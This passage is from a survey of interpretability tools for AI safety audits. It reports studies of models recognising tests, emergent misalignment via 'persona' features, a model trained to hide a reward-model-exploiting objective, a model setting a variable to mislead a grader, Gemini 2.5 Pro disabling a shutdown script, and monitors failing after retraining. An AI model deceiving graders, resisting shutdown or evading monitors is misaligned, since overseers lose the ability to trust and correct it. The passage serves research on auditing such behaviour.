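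In later work, several designs missed nearly all the rare features in artificial data even when they had enough latents, which suggests that size isn't the only problem. Training data can also be the limit. Movva and colleagues measured how much predictive information was lost at each step of their method. For headlines, replacing the embeddings with latents lowered AUROC by 0.08, and larger dictionaries didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to learn from. For speeches, no information was lost at this step, but some was lost when they kept only 20 of the 4,096 latents. That information was still in the dictionary, so a longer list of hypotheses could have recovered some of it.

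### Explaining a text classifier with 20 concepts

Full coverage is more realistic for a model that does one narrow task. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of extracting 20 concepts from models that classify news, film reviews and tweets. None of the five uses examples labelled for a concept. Independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method, and the ordinary TopK autoencoder use only the activations. The other three also learn from the classifier's predictions: ConceptSHAP, which comes from Yeh and colleagues' work on completeness; HI-Concept, which is trained to find concepts that affect the prediction; and ClassifSAE, which the paper introduces.

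ClassifSAE is a TopK autoencoder with two additions to its loss. The first trains a small classifier to reproduce the model's predictions from a chosen group of latents, which concentrates the relevant concepts in that group. The second penalizes any latent that fires on more than 10% of the sentences. The table shows averages over seven models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, and four datasets.

| Method | Predictions preserved | Predictions changed by removing a concept | Similarity of sentences with the concept | Sentences that activate a concept |
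|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| TopK autoencoder | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

The first column shows completeness, the share of predictions that stay the same when the 20 concepts replace the original activation. Every method scores well, including ICA, whose components fire on every sentence and seem to mean almost nothing. A set of concepts can therefore be nearly complete without explaining anything to a person.

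HI-Concept's concepts had the largest effect on predictions, while ClassifSAE's were the most coherent. Both advantages partly reflect the methods' training. HI-Concept's loss includes a proxy for the effect measured in the second column. ClassifSAE's penalty on frequent latents raised sentence similarity in a separate test, probably because a latent that fires on fewer sentences can be specific to a narrower topic. The similarity measure also gives higher scores to topics than to properties such as sarcasm, which can occur in sentences about anything.

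The second column counts only sentences in which the concept is active, so rare concepts aren't at a disadvantage. For a global explanation, how often a concept is active also matters. By a rough calculation, removing a typical ClassifSAE concept changes about 1% of all predictions, compared with about 10% for HI-Concept.

Le Bail and colleagues claim that ClassifSAE had the highest sentence similarity in every case, but in their own results for Llama 3.1 8B, ConceptSHAP averaged slightly higher (0.39 against 0.37). On the same model, ClassifSAE's concepts affected predictions more than HI-Concept's (17.6% against 7.3%), and training took 14 minutes instead of 84. The results support using the classifier's predictions to guide an autoencoder, but they don't show how this approach would compare with probes for concepts a person had listed. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse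 Autoencoders* (2026) also points out that an autoencoder can be combined with labels, even though it finds concepts without them.

### Discovering concepts first and naming them afterwards

A concept bottleneck normally starts with a list of concepts, and the model may not represent all of them. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reversed the order. They worked with CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in the same vector space. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's picture vectors and named each latent after the word whose text vector was closest to the latent's direction:

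name of latent i = the word v with the highest cosine similarity between dᵢ and CLIP's vector for v

The names for the latents came from 20,000 common English words. A sparse linear classifier then predicted a picture's class from the named latents. A new task requires a new classifier, but the dictionary does not need to be retrained.

With one version of CLIP, this bottleneck classified 72.9% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. An ordinary linear probe scored 73.3%, and bottlenecks with concepts chosen for the task scored 59.6% to 72.2%. This bottleneck was also the best of the bottlenecks at recognising scenes, but an older design did better on two sets of small pictures. Making the classifier interpretable therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, and general concepts mostly did as well as those chosen for the task.

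The names depend on the vocabulary. Two latents shared the name "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those phrases to the vocabulary gave them different names. When the researchers removed the word "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon".

Correct concept names let people improve the classifier. Rao and colleagues trained one on pictures in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, so it could rely on the background. They then kept only the concepts whose names described birds. On pictures with mixed backgrounds, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4% overall and from 57.5% to 71.3% for water birds on land. Marks proposed a similar test for harmful prompts, in which a person excludes latents that look irrelevant. The method probably worked better here than it did for text because it is easy to tell a bird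 from its background by name.

A smaller result from the same study agrees with Peng and colleagues. When the researchers already had a list of attributes to find in pictures of scenes, asking CLIP directly about each one matched the human labels better than the discovered latents did (an overlap of 22.0 versus 18.3).

Language models have no equivalent of CLIP's shared space, so a text version has to name its latents using automated interpretation or another of the methods described earlier. Its classifier can use either the latents or their descriptions. Rao and colleagues' classifier uses the latents, so a wrong name does not affect its accuracy but misleads anyone who reads the explanation. HypotheSAEs makes its final predictions from a language model's judgement of whether each text fits the description, so a wrong description makes the predictions worse and someone may notice. Switching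 from latents to descriptions lowered the share of variance explained in the Yelp ratings by six percentage points but did not reduce predictive performance on the speeches.

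## What each approach has contributed to safety audits

An auditor looking for a danger that someone has already described, such as a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test, can fit a direction to labelled examples, as Google DeepMind did for harmful intent. If nobody has described the problem, the auditor has nothing to label, and Peng and colleagues expect discovered features to be most useful in such cases. Many real audits fall in between, because they start from odd behaviour with an unknown cause.

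### A model that recognises its tests

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files before a compliance scan. It misbehaved in none of them, but more than 80% of its responses mentioned that the situation looked like a test, so the perfect score may be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes how researchers weakened this recognition and reran the scenarios.

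Researchers took four directions from contrastive pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt describes an AI being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second describes an AI talking with a user. The researchers subtracted the second prompt's activation from the first's and steered away from the resulting vector at every token.

Ten more directions came from a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's middle layer. Four were features that were much more active on misalignment tests in the final model than in an early snapshot. One of these, labelled "fake or suspicious content", promotes words such as "fraud". The researchers found the other six by ad hoc methods, such as looking for features whose directions resembled the contrastive vectors.

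Steering away from any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. For some vectors, it also led to misconduct, in at most 8–9% of scenarios and usually in 5% or fewer. Ten random features, applied at the same length as the chosen ones, reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misconduct, so the strength of the edit alone is unlikely to explain the results. The highest misconduct rate was below the 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

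Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that, despite all the research on sparse autoencoders, the best method in this case was a vector from a single pair of prompts. Neel Nanda, who leads the team behind that post, also said in a talk that simple steering had worked better than complex methods (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

The experiment is too small and uneven to rank the methods precisely. With 100 scenarios, a lead of three percentage points is three scenarios. Anthropic also gave every feature the same length but let the lengths of the contrastive vectors vary, and it tuned the strengths by hand. A more cautious reading is that two sentences were enough to produce an effect that a large dictionary did not clearly improve on.

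It is also hard to tell what the edits removed. Steering away from "fake or suspicious content" might make a model less wary of wrongdoing in general, which would increase misconduct for reasons unrelated to tests. Anthropic therefore checked whether the features predicted misconduct without steering, using 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly.

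Nobody needed a sparse autoencoder to discover this problem, because the model kept mentioning it. Another method in the same audit made the change during training easier to see, and it needed neither labelled examples nor activations. It exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for the next token:

amplified score = new score + α·(new score − old score)

If the new model gives a token a score of 3 and the old one gives it 2, an α of 1 raises the score to 4. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in this way made mentions of tests more frequent and often moved them earlier in the response. The features added evidence about the prompts themselves. The "fake or suspicious content" feature had become more active even on text that the model was only reading, so the increase wasn't due only to the model's own remarks.

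A whole set of tests can become unusable if a model recognises them as tests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. Haiku often mentioned being tested, and Anthropic expected it to recognise the tests even when it did not mention them.

Probes are the obvious choice for continuous monitoring because they take so little compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls himself a convert to probes, which he describes as simple, boring and effective. Deception is harder to detect than cyberattacks or harmful requests because the labels have to separate lies from honest mistakes. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect benchmark score and still miss strategic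 deception.

### Persona features

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They first showed that training on incorrect advice had the same effect. For example, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

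The autoencoder had 2.1 million latents and was trained on GPT-4o's activations from ordinary pretraining text. Wang and colleagues ran 44 test questions through the model before and after the harmful training and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activation rose most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one. Ten latents stood out for causing malicious answers while leaving at least 90% of the text coherent. Steering the harmfully trained models in the opposite direction made them less malicious.

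The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a role. Several others respond to sarcasm. This suggests why narrow training has such broad effects. The model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, and training it on bad advice strengthens some of the nastier characters who would give such advice, which also brings out the rest of their behaviour.

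Once found, the toxic persona latent could serve as a monitor, because the rise in its activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It also gave an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, malicious answers appeared only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the latent was already clearly more active at 5%. A model trained to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others, and the latent was more active in that model too.

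A simpler method, subtracting the original model's average activation from the harmfully trained model's, would also give a direction that a monitor could use. But that direction would be a single unnamed vector, and nothing in it would suggest looking at sarcasm or fictional villains. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the autoencoder than with simpler methods for finding directions. Reading what the model wrote was enough with o3-mini, though, because it reasons in words before it answers. When they rewarded it for giving bad answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

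The researchers caution that this result is limited because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it easily and had a set of questions that triggered it. The harmful training was also short and narrow, so its effects were likely to stand out. When they ranked latents using the training examples instead of the test questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. An auditor who knew nothing about the problem could therefore have found these latents, but would have had to recognise their importance without the steering test, which needs a known behaviour to measure.

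In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues later found similar features in four other open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

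### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues designed a more demanding test in 2025, the auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to identify it. The first team trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it predicted a reward model (a network that grades responses during training) would score highly. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal the reason.

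*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams found the objective, but their success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data. The team without that access failed to find it.

Bricken and colleagues later gave the investigation to an AI agent. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the synthetic documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The first autoencoder may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agent search for incriminating documents in the model's training data.

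If so, an ordinary search engine should do as well, and it did when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let an agent search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. It did worse when it could also search the data from later training, because it expected the problem to come from there and spent its time on that data.

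### An autoencoder that writes in English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic wanted a tool that could succeed without the training data. Their natural language autoencoder compresses an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, rather than using a dictionary of directions, and then rebuilds the activation from that text. People can read the text without first working out what thousands of latents mean.

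It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, V, receives an activation in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a text. The reconstructor, R, reads only this text and outputs an activation. Training lowers the average error:

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes texts more likely if they lead to accurate reconstructions.

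This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person. In early experiments, some verbalisers drifted into gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the preceding text, and they penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. With the summaries alone, the reconstructor explains about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raises this to 60–80%.

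To check that the verbaliser's text reflects something the model uses, the researchers returned to the rhyme that ended in "rabbit". At the line break, the text for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned rabbits. The researchers rewrote it to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two. When the steering was strong enough, the line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were strange.

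Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports results from the auditing game. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if its report showed that the model was exploiting biases it knew were documented. The natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder had both been trained on generic text that did not include the invented study. Auditors without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

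In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the verbaliser's text for that response mentioned known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting it to the other quirks. Sparse autoencoders often lack features for rare concepts, and this idea did not appear in the text this one was trained on.

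Some features of the set-up make 12–15% higher than an auditor could expect elsewhere. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained a natural language autoencoder on a later layer, individual quirks appeared in its texts, but reward models never did. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also adjusted the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, though this would have helped the sparse autoencoder too.

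The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the invented study. Its description of the study may have come from those weights instead of the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor, who learns the secret either way, but it matters more for the claim that the text describes the activation. Giving the same verbaliser activations from an untampered Haiku would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

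The method can also compare models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to keep a word secret, as in the party game Taboo. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and put the difference into words. For most of the models, this revealed the secret word.

### Plausible but false descriptions

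Natural language autoencoders can produce false claims about a prompt. For the rhyme about the rabbit, one text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation from the prompt, but the phrase wasn't there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually fit the general subject. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims were more often true if they were about themes rather than details, or if they recurred across neighbouring tokens.

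Anyone with the prompt can check a verbaliser's claims about it. Auditors most want claims about motives, such as whether the model is trying to mislead someone, but they can't check those against the prompt. If the verbaliser's descriptions of text contain made-up details, its descriptions of motives may too.

It is unclear whether more training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased with standard training, even as the texts became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen proposes a different reward, based on the whole range of activations that would fit a text, and reports that it limits the increase without making the texts less useful.

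More worryingly, the training never compares a true description with a false one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether this matters by using the reconstructor to rank descriptions by how well they fit an activation. When the alternatives described activations from other conversations, the reconstructor ranked the right description highest in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to a false one, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

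The second test had 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result is consistent with guessing. The test also treats the verbaliser's own text as the true description. If some of the claims Denamganaï changed were already false, the original text should have no advantage with the reconstructor, and that alone would move the score towards 50%. The study covers only one autoencoder, but it shows that a text can identify one activation among many and still be unreliable on the detail an auditor cares about.

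### Unspoken suspicion and later system cards

Anthropic has used the new method to look for cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, generated a text for each token, and counted the response as showing recognition if any of the texts referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 recognized a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on 16% of the tests for destructive actions in code. The figure was below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

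These percentages depend heavily on the number of texts. If each text had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, a response with 50 texts would count as aware 26% of the time. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. As a check, they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests. They also checked the unsupervised tool against a supervised direction, a contrastive vector for being tested. The measure rose when they steered the model towards this vector and fell when they steered away.

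A linear probe might also detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, or someone could ask the model afterwards. But the question may prompt the model to work out something it had not represented earlier, and a deceptive model may lie. A probe avoids both problems and takes much less compute, so it would be the natural baseline when auditors already know which danger to look for.

The case for natural language autoencoders is stronger when auditors don't know what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts the autoencoder produced mentioned Russian well before the model replied and before any obvious clue in the prompt. Researchers then suspected, and found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. A search for prompts and answers in different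 languages would also have found these examples, but someone would first have had to think of running it.

In two other cases, reading the output revealed the misconduct, and the new method contributed only a possible motive. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then set a variable to indicate that it had used none, a contradiction anyone could see by comparing the code with the variable. According to the verbaliser's text, the variable was meant to mislead a grader. In the other, the researchers' rigged calculator returned 492, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. A graph of feature influences, like the one for Haiku's rhyme, indicated that the model had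 worked out 491 before it called the tool.

Sparse autoencoders have remained in use alongside the newer tools. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 lists sparse-autoencoder features among the practical tools for investigating behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the card for Mythos Preview, mentions features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

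Such statements are only as reliable as the labels behind them. A feature that fires on stories about guilt could also fire when a model reads about someone else's wrongdoing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern about another Anthropic card, arguing that it underestimates test recognition. The paper also argues that because the card's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they judge, agreement between them may reflect shared assumptions.

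Computing requirements also limit what each tool can do. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. It is therefore better suited to transcripts already flagged by a monitor that uses less compute.

### Working tools or near-complete understanding

Interpretability researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer a whole model so that they could check every part of it for dangerous behaviour. This is no longer the main goal of Google DeepMind's team. Its post argues that a near-complete account of a model still seems far out of reach. Dictionaries leave a substantial error that shows no sign of disappearing. Experiments are also hard to interpret, because when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate. Models now also act over many steps and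 use outside tools, which adds complexity.

The team now judges methods by their success on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in current models that resemble the ones it expects to matter later. It starts with the simplest method and moves to a more complicated one only if that fails. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

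By this standard, the team still values sparse autoencoders mainly for discovery. It considers the auditing game a good proxy task because winning requires some understanding of the model.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would be useful. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements. Google DeepMind's researchers agree that some of the field should do open-ended work, but disagree about how much. They think too many people already choose it because it is more enjoyable.

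The strongest reason to want near-complete understanding is that partial tools are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability p that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a tool that detects a share d of such objectives and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

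If the probability of a hidden objective is 50% before an audit and the detection rate is 15%, close to the best result in the auditing game, a clean audit lowers the probability only to 46%. With a detection rate of 95%, it would fall to about 5%. But researchers can measure the detection rate only on problems they have planted, and the rate could be quite different for problems that arise by themselves. Repeating the audit may not help much either, because every run could miss the objective for the same reason, such as reading the wrong layer.

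A probe has the same weakness, since the absence of an alarm is informative only about dangers similar to the probe's training examples. A monitor can also become less reliable if developers keep retraining the model until the alarms stop. The retraining may remove the problem, or it may only change how the model represents the problem to a form the monitor misses.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses two kinds of argument for safety that don't depend on a clean audit. One is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. The other is that the safeguards around the model would prevent such harm even if the model tried to cause it.
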